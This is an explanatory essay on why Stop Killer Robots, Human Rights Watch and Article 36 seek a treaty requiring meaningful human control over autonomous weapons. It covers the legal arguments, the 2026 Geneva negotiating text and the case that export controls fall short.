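# Stop Killer Robots, Human Rights Watch and Article 36: why they want a treaty on autonomous weapons and not only transfer controls

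## The coalition and its case against autonomous weapons

An autonomous weapons system, once a person has activated it, uses sensor data to select targets and apply force to them without further human input. Since 2012, Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations (NGOs), has asked states for a treaty that would ban some of these weapons and require human control over the rest. Most of the diplomacy has taken place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose protocols ban or restrict particular kinds of weapon, such as landmines and blinding lasers. Its member states decide by consensus and have discussed autonomous weapons since May 2014. Their review conference in November 2026 ended without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* that the 128 countries will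 keep talking until 2028.

### What counts as an autonomous weapon

The Harpy, an Israeli munition, is an example. Its crew launches it towards an area where they expect to find enemy air defences. It circles there until its sensor picks up a radar's emissions, then dives at the source and explodes. The crew chose the area and the type of target, but nobody chose that particular radar or the minute of the strike. Campaigners call the pattern of sensor data that a system treats as a target its target profile. The Harpy's is a radar signal, and other systems could use heat, weight or shape. Stop Killer Robots' *Autonomous weapons and digital dehumanization* (2023) likewise classes a weapon as autonomous when sensor processing, rather than an immediate human command, determines which object it hits, where and when.

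A remotely piloted drone is not an autonomous weapon, because although it may fly itself for hours, a person watches the video feed and decides to fire. Nor is software that only recommends targets, such as Israel's Lavender and Gospel systems, because a person still has to approve and carry out the attack. The difference is smaller in practice, since an officer who has no time to check a list of targets before approving it contributes very little to the decision. The campaigners know this, and they treat such software as a separate problem. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) calls for an immediate moratorium on using AI as the basis for targeting decisions, and leaves autonomous weapons to the treaty.

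The definition is broad enough to include missile defences such as Israel's Iron Dome and the American Phalanx gun, which fire at incoming projectiles and which the coalition does not ask states to scrap. In its early years the coalition spoke instead of "fully autonomous weapons", meaning systems that select and engage targets without meaningful human control. Meaningful human control requires people to understand, limit and answer for each use of force. States have still not agreed on a definition, as Stop Killer Robots noted in its review of 2025, so it is harder to say whether the weapons already exist. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the Geneva body that promotes the laws of war, has no doubt that they do. Its *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons*, an advocacy paper of June 2026, describes them as spreading fast. Human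 Rights Watch lists Ukraine's Saker Scout, Russia's Lancet and, "reportedly", the Turkish Kargu-2 in Libya. It is hard to establish from outside whether any of these has attacked a person whom no human had picked out, because the same drone can often run with or without an operator's approval.

### The organisations

Human Rights Watch (HRW) is an international NGO that investigates abuses and campaigns against them. It worked for the treaties against landmines (1997) and cluster munitions (2008), and in October 2012 it founded the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots with six other NGOs. Mary Wareham of HRW coordinated the campaign until 2021, according to HRW's 2024 submission to the UN secretary-general. The campaign had about 270 member organisations at that point. It now has more than 300, in over 75 countries, according to Stop Killer Robots' *About Us* page. A steering committee of twelve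 NGOs, including HRW and Article 36, leads the campaign.

Article 36 is a small British group of weapons-policy specialists. It is named after article 36 of Additional Protocol I (1977) to the Geneva Conventions, which obliges states to review whether a new weapon would break international law. The group's best-known contribution is the phrase "meaningful human control". Its *Autonomous Weapons* page calls, as the wider campaign does, for a legal instrument that prohibits "fundamentally unacceptable" systems and ensures meaningful human control over all others.

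Much of the legal argument comes from Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic (IHRC), where students work on human rights cases and research under supervision. The clinic has co-written most of Human Rights Watch's (HRW) more than two dozen reports on autonomous weapons. Bonnie Docherty, who teaches at the clinic and is HRW's senior arms adviser, was lead author on their latest long study, *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025). This arrangement has kept the case consistent for over a decade, but it also means that the earlier research these reports cite for legal conclusions is often HRW and IHRC's own.

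### *Losing Humanity* and the laws of war

HRW and IHRC published *Losing Humanity: The Case against Killer Robots* on 19 November 2012, a month after the campaign began. Until then people had tended to conflate autonomous weapons with drones. Duck of Minerva, an academic blog on world politics, credited HRW with distinguishing the two by the human's role. With a human "in the loop", the machine fires only on a person's command. With a human "on the loop", it selects targets and fires by itself while a person watches and can override it. With the human "out of the loop", it does so without anyone able to override it. HRW and IHRC objected to this last kind, and also to systems whose supervisor has too little time or information to override them in practice.

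Their argument starts from international humanitarian law, the rules for conduct in war. Its principle of distinction requires fighters to tell combatants from civilians and to attack only combatants and military objects. In many current wars, combatants wear no uniform and live among civilians, so soldiers have to judge people's intentions from small cues in their behaviour. HRW and IHRC gave the example of a frightened mother running after her two children, who are playing with toy guns near a soldier. A soldier can recognise that the mother is afraid and the children are playing, while a machine might register only one person running towards it and two more with weapons.

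The principle of proportionality forbids an attack when the civilian harm the attacker expects would be excessive in relation to the military advantage. Harm and advantage have no common unit of measurement, and either can change within minutes if, say, a bus pulls up beside the target. The law leaves the weighing to a commander's reasonable judgement. HRW and IHRC argued that programmers could not write the answers in advance because they could not foresee the cases.

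Michael Schmitt, a law professor at the US Naval War College, replied in 2013 that this argument is not enough to justify a general ban. He argued that a weapon that cannot tell civilians from soldiers may still be lawful where there are no civilians, such as against warships on the high seas or tanks in an empty desert, and that a commander can weigh proportionality before launching it. His point has held up well, and the coalition now partly accepts it in effect, since it would allow some autonomous weapons within limits on place, time and type of target.

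In addition to those two principles, HRW and IHRC invoked the Martens Clause, first adopted at the 1899 Hague peace conference. In situations that no treaty covers, the clause keeps civilians and combatants under the protection of established custom, "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience". *Heed the Call* (2018), a later HRW report on the clause, concludes that fully autonomous weapons would fail on both humanity and conscience. The evidence on conscience consists largely of signed calls for a ban from thousands of scientists and AI experts, more than 24 Nobel Peace laureates and more than 160 religious leaders and organisations. These show strong objections among people who have thought about the matter, but are weaker evidence of what the general public thinks. Lawyers disagree on whether the clause can make a weapon unlawful by itself or only guides the reading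 of other rules. The clause has been more useful in prompting new law. HRW says concerns of this kind helped bring about the 1995 CCW protocol banning blinding lasers.

HRW and IHRC also argued that autonomous weapons would remove human restraint, which protects civilians even though the laws of war do not require it. Most people resist killing, and a soldier who feels pity may hold fire even where the law would permit a shot. Troops have also refused orders to fire on their own people, and a ruler with autonomous weapons would not have to fear such a refusal.

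### The accountability gap

The last argument in *Losing Humanity* concerns who would be held responsible for an unlawful killing. HRW and IHRC accept that existing criminal law would cover someone who launches an autonomous weapon to murder civilians. It is harder to hold anyone responsible when the weapon kills unlawfully and nobody intended or foresaw it.

Human Rights Watch argues that the operator of an autonomous weapon could not be held liable for its actions under the doctrine of command responsibility. Under that doctrine, a superior is liable for the crimes of subordinates if the superior knew or should have known of them and failed to prevent or punish them. In its view, an operator cannot foresee what an unpredictable system will do, so cannot prevent it, and punishing a machine is meaningless because it can feel neither pain nor loss. Suing the manufacturer looks no more promising,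 at least in the United States, where courts have generally shielded defence contractors from liability for the equipment they supply. HRW and IHRC use the term "accountability gap" for the resulting situation, in which a violation has a victim but there is no one a court could fairly convict.

Schmitt replied that a person still decides to deploy the weapon and can be held accountable for that decision. This seems right when the commander knew the system was unreliable, because launching it anyway is reckless. The argument is weaker when a system passed its tests and then failed in a way its users had no reason to expect. Legislators could narrow the remaining accountability gap by requiring states or manufacturers to compensate victims regardless of fault. That would help victims, but nobody would stand trial, and HRW holds that victims are owed both compensation and a trial.

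HRW and IHRC therefore recommended that states prohibit the development, production and use of fully autonomous weapons through a binding international instrument, pass national laws to the same effect, and review relevant technologies from the earliest stage of development. They also asked roboticists to adopt a professional code of conduct.

### Could machines obey the law better than soldiers?

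Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, had made the opposing case before *Losing Humanity* appeared. He argued that a robot has no life to protect, so it need not shoot first when in doubt, and that it would not act out of panic or revenge. As evidence of how human soldiers behave, he cites a 2006 US Army survey of troops in Iraq, in which about one in ten soldiers and marines admitted to mistreating civilians or needlessly damaging their property. On this view, if imperfect software still did better than people, a ban would lead to more civilian deaths.

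Part of the coalition's reply rests on a forecast by Human Rights Watch, which finds it "implausible" that such systems could ever make the judgements that the right to life demands, in war or in peace. That forecast is a risky basis for a permanent ban, given how far machine perception has come since 2012. The ICRC instead cites experience, observing that today's most technologically sophisticated wars have brought widespread devastation and no better outcomes for civilians. But those outcomes are better evidence of how armies choose to use precise weapons than of what a machine could do under strict orders.

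The rest of the reply does not depend on how accurate the weapons are. HRW and IHRC argue that respect for human dignity depends on how the decision to kill is made, so even a system that never made an error would violate it. In their view, the decision must be made by someone who understands what a life is worth and bears the weight of taking it. Christof Heyns, the UN special rapporteur who brought the issue to the Human Rights Council in 2013, wrote that machines "lack morality and mortality" and so should not hold the power of life and death. The accountability argument also applies even if unlawful killings are very rare, because each one leaves a family with a claim to justice. In Human Rights Watch's *Urgent Need for Treaty on Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025), Docherty grants that soldiers and police often violate rights egregiously, but argues that replacing them with machines would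 be worse because people are at least able to uphold rights and understand what they have done.

The dignity argument is the hardest part of the case to refute, but accepting it would also require the greatest sacrifice. If autonomous weapons killed fewer civilians, refusing them would mean that some people died so that others were not killed in a degrading way. It is also not obvious that being killed by a sensor-triggered weapon is more degrading than being killed by an artillery shell fired at a map reference. The coalition can answer that someone judged, at the time, that there was reason to fire the shell. The two sides disagree about how much that judgement matters to the person the shell kills, and better engineering will not settle the question. The argument applies to weapons that target people, but hardly at all to those that target radars.

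### Policing and human rights law

*Losing Humanity* deals mainly with war. *A Hazard to Human Rights* extends the case to police and border guards, who are bound by stricter law. A soldier may generally shoot an enemy combatant on sight, but a police officer may use force only if it is necessary and proportionate to the threat, and lethal force only as a last resort to protect life. HRW and IHRC argue that a machine would struggle to meet each of these conditions, most clearly the last, because officers often avoid shooting by talking someone down. People may also behave oddly in front of an armed robot, which could mistake their fear for a threat.

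The case against autonomous weapons is clearest at protests, where a crowd may contain peaceful marchers, a few violent ones and people defending themselves, and some may wear masks or carry mock weapons as part of their message. The UN Human Rights Committee, which interprets the main treaty on civil and political rights, said in 2020 that police must never use fully autonomous weapons against an assembly. It had been more cautious in 2019, when it addressed the right to life in general and advised against developing such weapons unless their use can be shown to conform with that right. HRW and IHRC oppose that exception.

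The study's other arguments vary in strength. On discrimination, Human Rights Watch cites tests of three commercial systems that classified gender from photographs. The error rate was at most 0.8 percent for light-skinned men, but for darker-skinned women it exceeded 20 percent in one system and 34 percent in the other two. In another test, an AI model would have used force against a person travelling backwards in a wheelchair, and more training data only increased the model's confidence in its mistake. Neither test involved a fielded weapon, but both show errors falling on particular groups. The privacy argument, that developers would need mass surveillance to train these systems, is narrower than HRW and IHRC suggest, because it applies to weapons that recognise people and has little bearing on those that home in on radars.

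The move into policing also affects the choice of remedy, because the CCW deals with armed conflict, and rules written only for war would not cover the police. HRW and IHRC want an instrument that applies in all circumstances.

States have three main ways to respond to autonomous weapons. A treaty would legally require the countries that join it to give up some of these weapons and keep the rest under human control. Transfer controls would limit who can obtain the technology by licensing or prohibiting the transfer of weapons, parts, software or know-how. Political declarations would publicly commit governments to responsible use without legally binding them.

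## The treaty they want and what meaningful human control requires

Article 36 began to promote the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013, and in its early papers it asked states to accept a duty to keep such control over individual attacks. The word "individual" matters because the laws of war require people to judge an attack before they carry it out, but set no clear limit on how large one attack may be. If a commander could count a week of autonomous strikes across a province as a single attack, one decision at the start would cover them all. In *Autonomous weapon systems* (2017), a discussion paper for the Geneva talks, the group said it wanted new law because autonomy would encourage states to stretch the meaning of "attack", leaving people with less and less to decide. This argument is stronger than HRW's forecast that machines will never judge well, because it would hold even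 if they did.

### Why "meaningful" and why "control"

Article 36 called "meaningful" a placeholder for the view that some human control is necessary, and accepted that "sufficient", "adequate" or "necessary" could replace it, though it preferred "meaningful". *The Need for and Elements of a New Treaty* (Docherty 2020) quotes a 2016 paper in which the group objected to "appropriate" because it depends on context, and to "effective" and "sufficient" because they concern outcomes. A navy could claim, for instance, that almost no control is appropriate in a fast battle at sea. It could also call its control effective because the weapon hit the right ship, even though nobody had chosen that ship as the target. "Sufficient" also suggests a bare minimum, while "meaningful" leaves room for the concern with dignity. The choice of word has diplomatic consequences because US military policy calls for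 "appropriate levels of human judgment".

A few states prefer the term "judgement" to "control". Article 36 regards control as the means by which a person's judgement affects what the machine does. An officer might think carefully before launching a weapon and then have no influence on what it does for the next six hours. The question of control covers those six hours, as well as what the operator's screen shows and what the operator knows about the place where the weapon will strike.

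HRW and IHRC's *New Weapons, Proven Precedent* (2020) adds a legal argument, which is that international law already uses control to decide who is responsible. Commanders, for example, answer for the crimes of troops under their "effective command and control". The word "effective" rules out control in name only. This precedent is a little awkward for the coalition, because Article 36 had rejected "effective", the term courts already use.

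### What the treaty would contain

By November 2019 the coalition had a worked-out proposal, Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Key Elements of a Treaty on Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2019), which Docherty and her students drafted. HRW and IHRC supplied the legal precedents a year later. The treaty would apply to every weapon that selects and engages targets by processing sensor data, including those that nobody objects to. It would contain a general obligation, two prohibitions and a set of positive obligations, which are things that states must do.

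The general obligation is to "maintain meaningful human control over the use of force". It governs conduct rather than a type of machine, so the drafters need not guess what engineers will build next. Because "use of force" is a term in both the laws of war and human rights law, the duty would bind police as well as armies. HRW and IHRC compare the obligation with article 48 of Additional Protocol I, which states the principle of distinction in general terms before later articles turn it into particular rules. Lawyers could rely on the general obligation where the proposed treaty's detailed provisions left a gap.

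The first prohibition covers the development, production and use of weapons that by their nature select and engage targets without meaningful human control. The campaign gives two examples. One is a system too complex for its users to understand, perhaps because it applies force based on earlier machine learning. The other is a system that can change its own critical settings without a person's permission. The ban would not cover a controllable weapon that an army uses carelessly. The closest precedent is the 1997 Mine Ban Treaty, which outlaws mines that explode when a person comes near them, but not mines that a soldier watches and sets off by remote control.

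The other prohibition covers weapons that use target profiles such as weight, heat or sound to select people. It would apply even if a commander had the weapon fully under control, because the coalition objects to killing anyone on the basis of such data. HRW and IHRC also warn that these weapons could discriminate, by design or through biased software. The coalition has grown firmer about this ban. In 2019 the campaign wrote only that a treaty "could" include it, but in October 2020 HRW and IHRC listed it among the prohibitions without that reservation. Article 36's *Considerations on the development of an international legal instrument on autonomous weapons* (2024), a submission to the UN secretary-general, puts it first in the group's list of rules.

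All other weapons that select targets by sensor would stay legal, and the positive obligations would keep them under control. To say what control consists of, the campaign divided it into components:

- **Decision-making:** the operator understands the surroundings and how the system works, including what it might take for a target, and has enough time to deliberate.
- **Technological:** the system behaves as people expect (predictability) and does so consistently (reliability). It sends the operator relevant information and allows a person to intervene after activation.
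- **Operational:** limits apply to the types of target, the area, the length of the operation, and the time between a person's legal assessment and the moment of force.

No single component is enough to make control meaningful. Article 36 noted in 2017 that the components can also offset one another, so a weapon with a broad target profile needs tighter limits on area and time than one with a narrow profile. The campaign left open which components a treaty should make compulsory.

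Article 36's 2024 version is shorter. It would require users to understand a system, including what will trigger it, to assess the place where they mean to use it, and to limit how long and over what area it operates enough to apply existing law. The treaty would ban any system that nobody could use in this way. Because the ban follows from these duties, negotiators would not need a separate technical description of the banned systems.

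### From a pre-emptive ban to a ban with rules

The demand used to be simpler. HRW and IHRC wanted states to outlaw fully autonomous weapons before anyone used them, as states had done with blinding lasers. As late as December 2016, they subtitled a report *The Dangers of Killer Robots and the Need for a Preemptive Ban*.

A ban of that kind needs a definition of what is banned, and the Geneva talks did not produce one. Some governments used "lethal autonomous weapons systems" for a broad class of technology, while others used it only for systems they considered unacceptable. Some governments also insisted that such weapons did not exist yet, which kept the systems they already owned out of the discussion. Article 36 pointed out that states could draw the line between acceptable and unacceptable weapons in the same place under either usage if they based it on human control.

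A remotely piloted drone becomes part of an autonomous weapon when a separate computer and sensor direct its fire, so negotiators cannot list autonomous weapons in a treaty by their hardware, as they would landmines. Article 36 therefore wants the rules to govern how people decide to use force, whether or not the system contains artificial intelligence.

In 2019 the campaign proposed combining prohibitions with positive obligations, which together would "effectively" ban systems that "amount to, or are used as" fully autonomous weapons. Diplomats call this the two-tier approach, and it is now the usual starting point in the international talks. People still use "ban" as shorthand for the treaty, although it would leave many autonomous weapons in service.

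### Three weapons under the proposed rules

In automatic mode, a warship's missile-defence system, such as the American Aegis, fires at objects that match its profile of an incoming missile, and nobody has time to approve each shot. The positive obligations would apply to it, and Article 36 believes that current practice already satisfies them, because the crew know what will make the system fire and decide where and for how long it runs. Neither prohibition would apply, since people can control the system and its targets are weapons. Whether the treaty should cover such systems is still disputed. Some governments want defensive systems left out, and for some of them this is a reason to keep the word "lethal" in the name of the Geneva talks.

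The ban on targeting people would not cover the Harpy, which attacks radars, even if its strike killed a radar's crew, because its target profile describes a radar emission and not a human body. Its trigger is also simple enough for a commander to understand, so it is not inherently uncontrollable. Its legality would depend on how its operators used it. Letting it search for ten minutes over desert they had just surveyed would probably be acceptable, but six hours over a city probably would not, since the enemy could move a radar next to a hospital in that time, or a civilian radar might match the profile.

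The coalition's papers give no figure for how many minutes or square kilometres are too many. It is also unclear whether the treaty would allow a munition that its crew cannot call back, because the campaign lists the power to intervene as a component but not as a fixed requirement. The ICRC (2026) proposes an extra limit, under which autonomous weapons could attack only "military objectives by nature", meaning things that are military whatever their current use. An air-defence radar would qualify, but an airport's radar would not, even if an army had started to use it.

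The coalition designed the second prohibition to cover a drone that attacks people by their heat signature. Such a drone would be illegal even on a battlefield without civilians, and even if the commander knew exactly how it worked. Heat does not distinguish a soldier from a farmer, or a fighter from someone the law protects because they are wounded or surrendering. Better sensors would not change Article 36's view, because the group holds that telling combatants from civilians is a commander's job.

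Governments that reject the ban can cite Schmitt's argument about places without civilians. Where only enemy soldiers are present and none is likely to surrender, a heat-seeking drone might break no existing rule. This is why the coalition needs a specific prohibition. The prohibition would not cover a drone whose operator picks out one person on a screen and then lets it follow that person's heat, because a human chose the target.

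### The objection that the standard is too vague

The lack of figures is a weakness beyond the Harpy's case. A government accused of using an uncontrolled weapon could answer that it considered its control meaningful, and the treaty would contain no measurable limit to prove it wrong. Article 36 conceded in 2017 that its tests were unlikely to form "a single hard boundary". Compliance would also be harder to inspect than it is for landmines, which inspectors can count in a depot. New software can turn a remotely operated drone into an autonomous one, and nobody can establish afterwards what an operator understood at launch.

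The coalition can reply that much of international law works this way. No treaty specifies how many civilian deaths are "excessive" or exactly how much control is "effective", and lawyers have worked out what both words mean by applying them to cases. Article 36 wants a short treaty that sets the general rules first and leaves particular technologies for later. For example, whether a machine-learned profile of an enemy tank is acceptable would depend on how that software works and what it leads the system to do. The group expects much of this work to be done in the weapons reviews that Additional Protocol I already requires. It has drafted questions for the reviewers, such as which other objects might match a profile, whether circumstances could change while the weapon is searching, and whether a commander can switch it off.

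This answers the charge of vagueness well, but it is a weaker answer to the charge that nobody could enforce the standard. States would review their own weapons, usually in private, and a state that wanted a lenient result could reach one. The campaign says that verification measures would help to prevent violations, but it has left the details for later. Negotiators could set numerical limits for some of the components, such as a maximum number of hours, although a limit that suits the open sea would be far too loose for a city. The ban on targeting people would be easier to enforce than the rest, because a captured drone's software, or its maker's sales brochure, may show that the drone looks for human bodies. That is a practical argument for the ban that does not depend on views about dignity.

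### The Geneva text of September 2026

Governments came closest to these ideas in the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), the CCW body that discusses autonomous weapons. The group, chaired by the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, met formally for 30 days over three years. It drafted a "set of elements of an instrument" and adopted it by consensus on the night of 4 September 2026. The table compares the coalition's demands with the adopted text. It relies on Human Rights Watch's description of the text that month and the chair's summary at a preparatory meeting a week later, transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

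| The coalition's demand | The text of September 2026 |
|---|---|
| Meaningful human control over all use of force, in war and policing | Control and human judgment, to ensure compliance with the law that applies in armed conflict |
| A ban on systems that by nature lack such control | Restrictions on systems that cannot comply with international humanitarian law |
| A ban on systems that target people | Absent from the draft; neither account mentions one in the final text |
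| Predictable and reliable systems that operators understand | A requirement that people can understand a system's use and expected effects; no mention of predictability or reliability |
| Rules on development and production as well as use | No references to design and development |
| A legally binding treaty | Elements of an instrument, "without prejudging its nature" |

The word "meaningful" had disappeared well before the final week. In 2025 the draft used the phrase "context-appropriate human judgment and control", which included both words Article 36 had argued against. *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details* (2025), a report by the disarmament monitoring group Reaching Critical Will, describes debates that September over what the phrase meant. In January 2026 Human Rights Watch told delegates that either this phrase or its own term, "meaningful human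 control", would be acceptable if the text expressly banned systems that inherently lack such control. This was consistent with Article 36's view of "meaningful" as a placeholder, but neither the phrase nor the ban made it into the text.

In Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), a statement delivered on 1 September, Docherty asked states to attach the word "human" to both "judgment" and "control". The chair's later summary attaches it only to "judgment", so a government might argue that software can supply the control. Docherty also praised the draft's list of what control involves, which included a responsible chain of command, limits on targets, time, space and number of engagements, the ability to deactivate the weapon, and a requirement that only a human change its targets or mission. According to the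 chair, the adopted text still specifies how people exercise control.

Losing the wording on predictability probably matters more. An earlier draft called on states to ensure that a weapon's effects were "adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable" to those responsible for its use. The chair took the passage out, and both HRW and the campaign asked for it back. Stop Killer Robots' *Box IV* (2026), a statement to the March session, argued that nobody can adequately understand a weapon's effects without these qualities. It also warned that realistic simulations, which the draft accepted as a form of testing, can only indicate how simpler systems will behave.

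The wording was back by the last session. On 3 September, according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) transcript, the chair defended a paragraph on understanding these weapons. He acknowledged that some delegations saw its terms as neither agreed in humanitarian law nor open to a shared interpretation, and said he had added explanations for that reason. The final text still dropped all four terms. Human Rights Watch blames "certain states, including Russia and the United States" for the late changes. If the complaint was that the terms were unclear, deleting them made the standard vaguer.

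Much of what remains repeats existing law. Human Rights Watch had already complained in January that the draft's prohibitions largely restated international humanitarian law, under which a weapon that cannot comply is already illegal. Under the September text, the heat-seeking drone would be unlawful only if it could not comply with that law, and a government could still claim that it can. The text would not cover police use.

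Several governments made clear that they thought they had conceded little. Türkiye joined the consensus on the understanding, recorded in the United Nations transcript, that the elements create no new legal obligations. At the preparatory meeting, Russia called human control important but said that each state should decide its "specific forms and methods", which would leave the standard with almost no content. Austria warned at the same meeting against a "myriad of national approaches" and said that the outcome was well below its expectations.

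Human Rights Watch nevertheless called the text a sufficient foundation for negotiations, in which it hoped to restore what the draft had lost. But the November review conference gave no mandate to negotiate. Armenia had also wanted the text to mention the risks of transferring these weapons and of their diversion to unauthorized users.

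## Why they hold that transfer controls leave the problem in place

Armenia was asking for the Geneva talks to cover weapons transfers, which governments already regulate. In most arms-producing countries, a company needs a licence to sell weapons abroad, and often to export civilian goods with military uses. Governments could extend these rules to autonomous weapons without waiting for a treaty, and some scholars think this would achieve more than asking for a ban.

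### How transfer controls work

Each state runs its own export licensing. The exporter applies, and officials look at the buyer and the likely use before they approve the sale, attach conditions or refuse it. Two international agreements make the national systems more alike.

The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of 42 states, most of them industrial exporters, that keeps common lists of weapons and of dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. Each member copies the lists into its own rules. Members also tell one another about sales to countries outside the group and refusals to sell to them, as Chertoff explains in *Perils of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems Proliferation* (2018). The arrangement is not a treaty, and each government decides alone whether to grant a licence. Before adding a dual-use item, members consider whether they can describe it clearly and control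 its export in practice, whether countries outside the group also make it, and whether another regime already covers it.

The Arms Trade Treaty is legally binding. It took effect on 24 December 2014 and has 118 parties, according to the United Nations' *Arms Trade Treaty* status page. The United States and Russia are not among them. Article 6 forbids some transfers, such as those that would break a UN arms embargo. If Article 6 does not forbid an export, Article 7 requires the exporting state to assess the risk that someone will use the arms for serious violations of humanitarian or human rights law, including violence against women and children. The state then considers what could reduce the risk. It must refuse the export if the risk is "overriding", according to a summary by SIPRI (2021), a Stockholm institute that studies the arms trade.

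Campaigners read these duties broadly. Control Arms (2026), an NGO coalition that works on the Arms Trade Treaty, points out that Article 6 also requires a risk assessment in practice, because officials cannot otherwise know whether one of its prohibitions applies. It adds that the duty falls on the whole state, so licensing officers have to gather what other ministries know. The Arms Trade Treaty does not define "overriding", so governments must interpret it case by case, much as they would have to interpret "meaningful" in the treaty Stop Killer Robots proposes.

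### The case for relying on them

Chertoff, who wrote his paper as a law student for the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, was mainly worried about armed groups. He argued that professional armies will be slow to field weapons that behave unpredictably, but that a group that wants to terrorise civilians has no such reason to wait. He thought it highly unlikely that any state would stop developing autonomous weapons over the risk that terrorists might get them, so he proposed that Wassenaar members put military-grade systems and their critical components on the control list.

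An armed group can also convert a shop-bought drone, which export licensing for weapons would not prevent. Chertoff answered that blueprints and code are not enough without tacit knowledge, the skill gained by working with a technology. He cited a Mexican cartel's drone that carried its bomb on a string, and Islamic State's chemical weapons, which drew on nearly two decades of work by Iraqi militants. If such groups cannot build good autonomous weapons, they have to get them from suppliers, who can make that harder.

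Later research has weakened this part of his case. *Assessing Autonomous Weapons as a Proliferation Risk*, a study by the London defence institute RUSI, concluded that the software, hardware and expertise for a minimal autonomous weapon are widely available and within the reach of armed groups. It also found that these homemade weapons are often fragile and that a single one makes little difference to a modern army, although large numbers could. Export controls may therefore still keep the better autonomous weapons from armed groups, but not all of them.

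Robert Trager, a political scientist, makes a different argument in a reply printed in Issues in Science and Technology's *Deliberating Autonomous Weapons*. He observes that major powers do not usually give up an important military technology unless they have a substitute. They signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons because they had nuclear weapons for the same purpose. When the Soviet Union cheated on a large scale, the other parties were not much less safe. Autonomous weapons will probably do things that no other weapon can, so he expects major powers to keep them, as will smaller states that fear their rivals will.

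In *The Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technologies*, Trager (2022) suggests a system like the one for nuclear weapons. A small number of states could develop and stockpile autonomous weapons, and those states would then have a reason to stop everyone else from getting the weapons. States that went without would receive security guarantees. He concedes that simple, small drones may spread anyway, but thinks building sophisticated swarms may take the resources of a large actor.

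Transfer controls also have a practical advantage, because a government can refuse to sell on its own and a few suppliers acting together can deny a buyer most of the market, whereas a single objector can block a decision in Geneva. The advantage is smaller when suppliers want a common rule, since Wassenaar also decides by consensus and Russia is a member. Suppliers would also have to agree on a definition of autonomous weapons, which the Geneva talks have failed to produce. Chertoff thought a definition would be easier to agree on for an export list, because listed weapons remain legal and governments could therefore include systems that are only nearly autonomous.

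A careless definition can still do damage. In 2013 Wassenaar members tried to control software for breaking into computers, but the wording also covered tools that researchers use to repair security flaws. The members did not agree on a correction until December 2017.

### Weapons that never cross a border

Stop Killer Robots, Human Rights Watch and Article 36 rarely argue against export controls explicitly. Stop Killer Robots' *Submission on Autonomous Weapon Systems to the United Nations Secretary-General* (2024) calls a legally binding instrument "the only effective way to start" addressing the problem, but does not discuss export licences. Their objection to relying on transfer controls therefore has to be inferred from their reasons for wanting a treaty.

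*Crunch Time on Killer Robots*, a briefing paper by Human Rights Watch (2021) and IHRC, gives those reasons most fully in its security section. Once one state develops autonomous weapons, they argue, its rivals will hurry to match it. The arms race could then spread the weapons to states or groups that care little about civilians or have criminal aims. Such spread is more likely than with nuclear weapons because autonomous weapons need no rare materials and are easier to mass-produce. Governments that risk fewer of their own soldiers may also go to war more readily, as Pakistan had told the Geneva talks. Once a conflict starts, the weapons' speed could escalate it before anyone can stop it.

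HRW and IHRC trace these dangers to development and production as well as use. Because humanitarian law mainly governs use, they want a treaty that covers all three. An export licence covers none of them because it applies only when a weapon or part leaves the country, and by then a rival may already have started its own programme. A state that builds autonomous weapons for its own army or police never needs one. The Arms Trade Treaty's principles even include respect for states' legitimate interest in acquiring arms for self-defence and in being able "to produce, export, import and transfer conventional arms" (UK government, 2015).

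The coalition has used this reasoning against other measures short of a treaty. When the United States and the Netherlands proposed voluntary commitments on military AI, Human Rights Watch (2023) objected that both texts allowed states to keep developing and acquiring autonomous weapons as long as they followed existing law. Export controls also allow this. Trager's system would go further by expressly authorising some states to have the weapons.

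*Crunch Time* also notes that all the states in the GGE had accepted that they must deal with the danger of these weapons spreading, including to terrorists. That position does not favour a treaty over licences, however, and Chertoff could have cited it to support his own proposal.

The security argument shows why export licences are not enough, but it supports the coalition's treaty less well than HRW and IHRC suggest. Remotely piloted drones also keep soldiers out of danger and may make war easier to start, yet the coalition does not ask states to ban them. States could still race to build the autonomous weapons that the treaty would allow, such as those that hunt radars, ships or tanks.

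The argument is strongest for small weapons that attack people. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who has campaigned for a ban since 2013, told diplomats in Geneva in 2015 that a quadcopter smaller than a tin of shoe polish could kill a person at close range with three grams of explosive, and that a shipping container could hold a million of them. Because no one would have to supervise each one, a single person could launch them all. In *Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2022), Russell calls the scenario speculative. If it is even roughly right, a government that only controlled its exports could still build such an arsenal at home.

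### What earlier treaties say about transfer

States have banned both the production and the transfer of weapons before. In *New Weapons, Proven Precedent*, Human Rights Watch and IHRC note that the treaties on chemical weapons, landmines and cluster munitions prohibit development, production, stockpiling, transfer and use, as well as helping anyone else do these things. The 2017 treaty on nuclear weapons also prohibits testing and threats of use. HRW and IHRC infer that states considered a ban on use alone insufficient for an unacceptable weapon.

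The 1995 protocol on blinding lasers, the coalition's usual example of a preemptive ban, is an awkward precedent for them. It prohibits only use and transfer and does not mention development or production, which *Crunch Time* says a treaty must cover. HRW and IHRC still count the protocol as a success. They could answer that blinding lasers are a much narrower class of weapon, as they acknowledge, and that armies had less reason to want them. Even so, the case suggests that a ban on use and transfer can sometimes be enough.

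The coalition's own list of what to regulate leaves out transfer. In 2020 HRW and IHRC asked for prohibitions on development, production and use, but not on transfer, although they had just described four treaties that ban it. Their 2021 list is the same. Transfer is also missing from the campaign's 2024 submission, which mentions obligations on "design, development, and use", and from Stop Killer Robots' policy brief *Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025), which asks for clear lines on "development and use".

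This gap is limited, because a state banned from producing a weapon will soon have none to sell. Until then, it could still sell old stock to a country outside the treaty, and it could arrange a deal between two such countries at any time. Negotiators could close the gap with a clause from the landmine treaty, and such a clause would be consistent with the coalition's reasoning.

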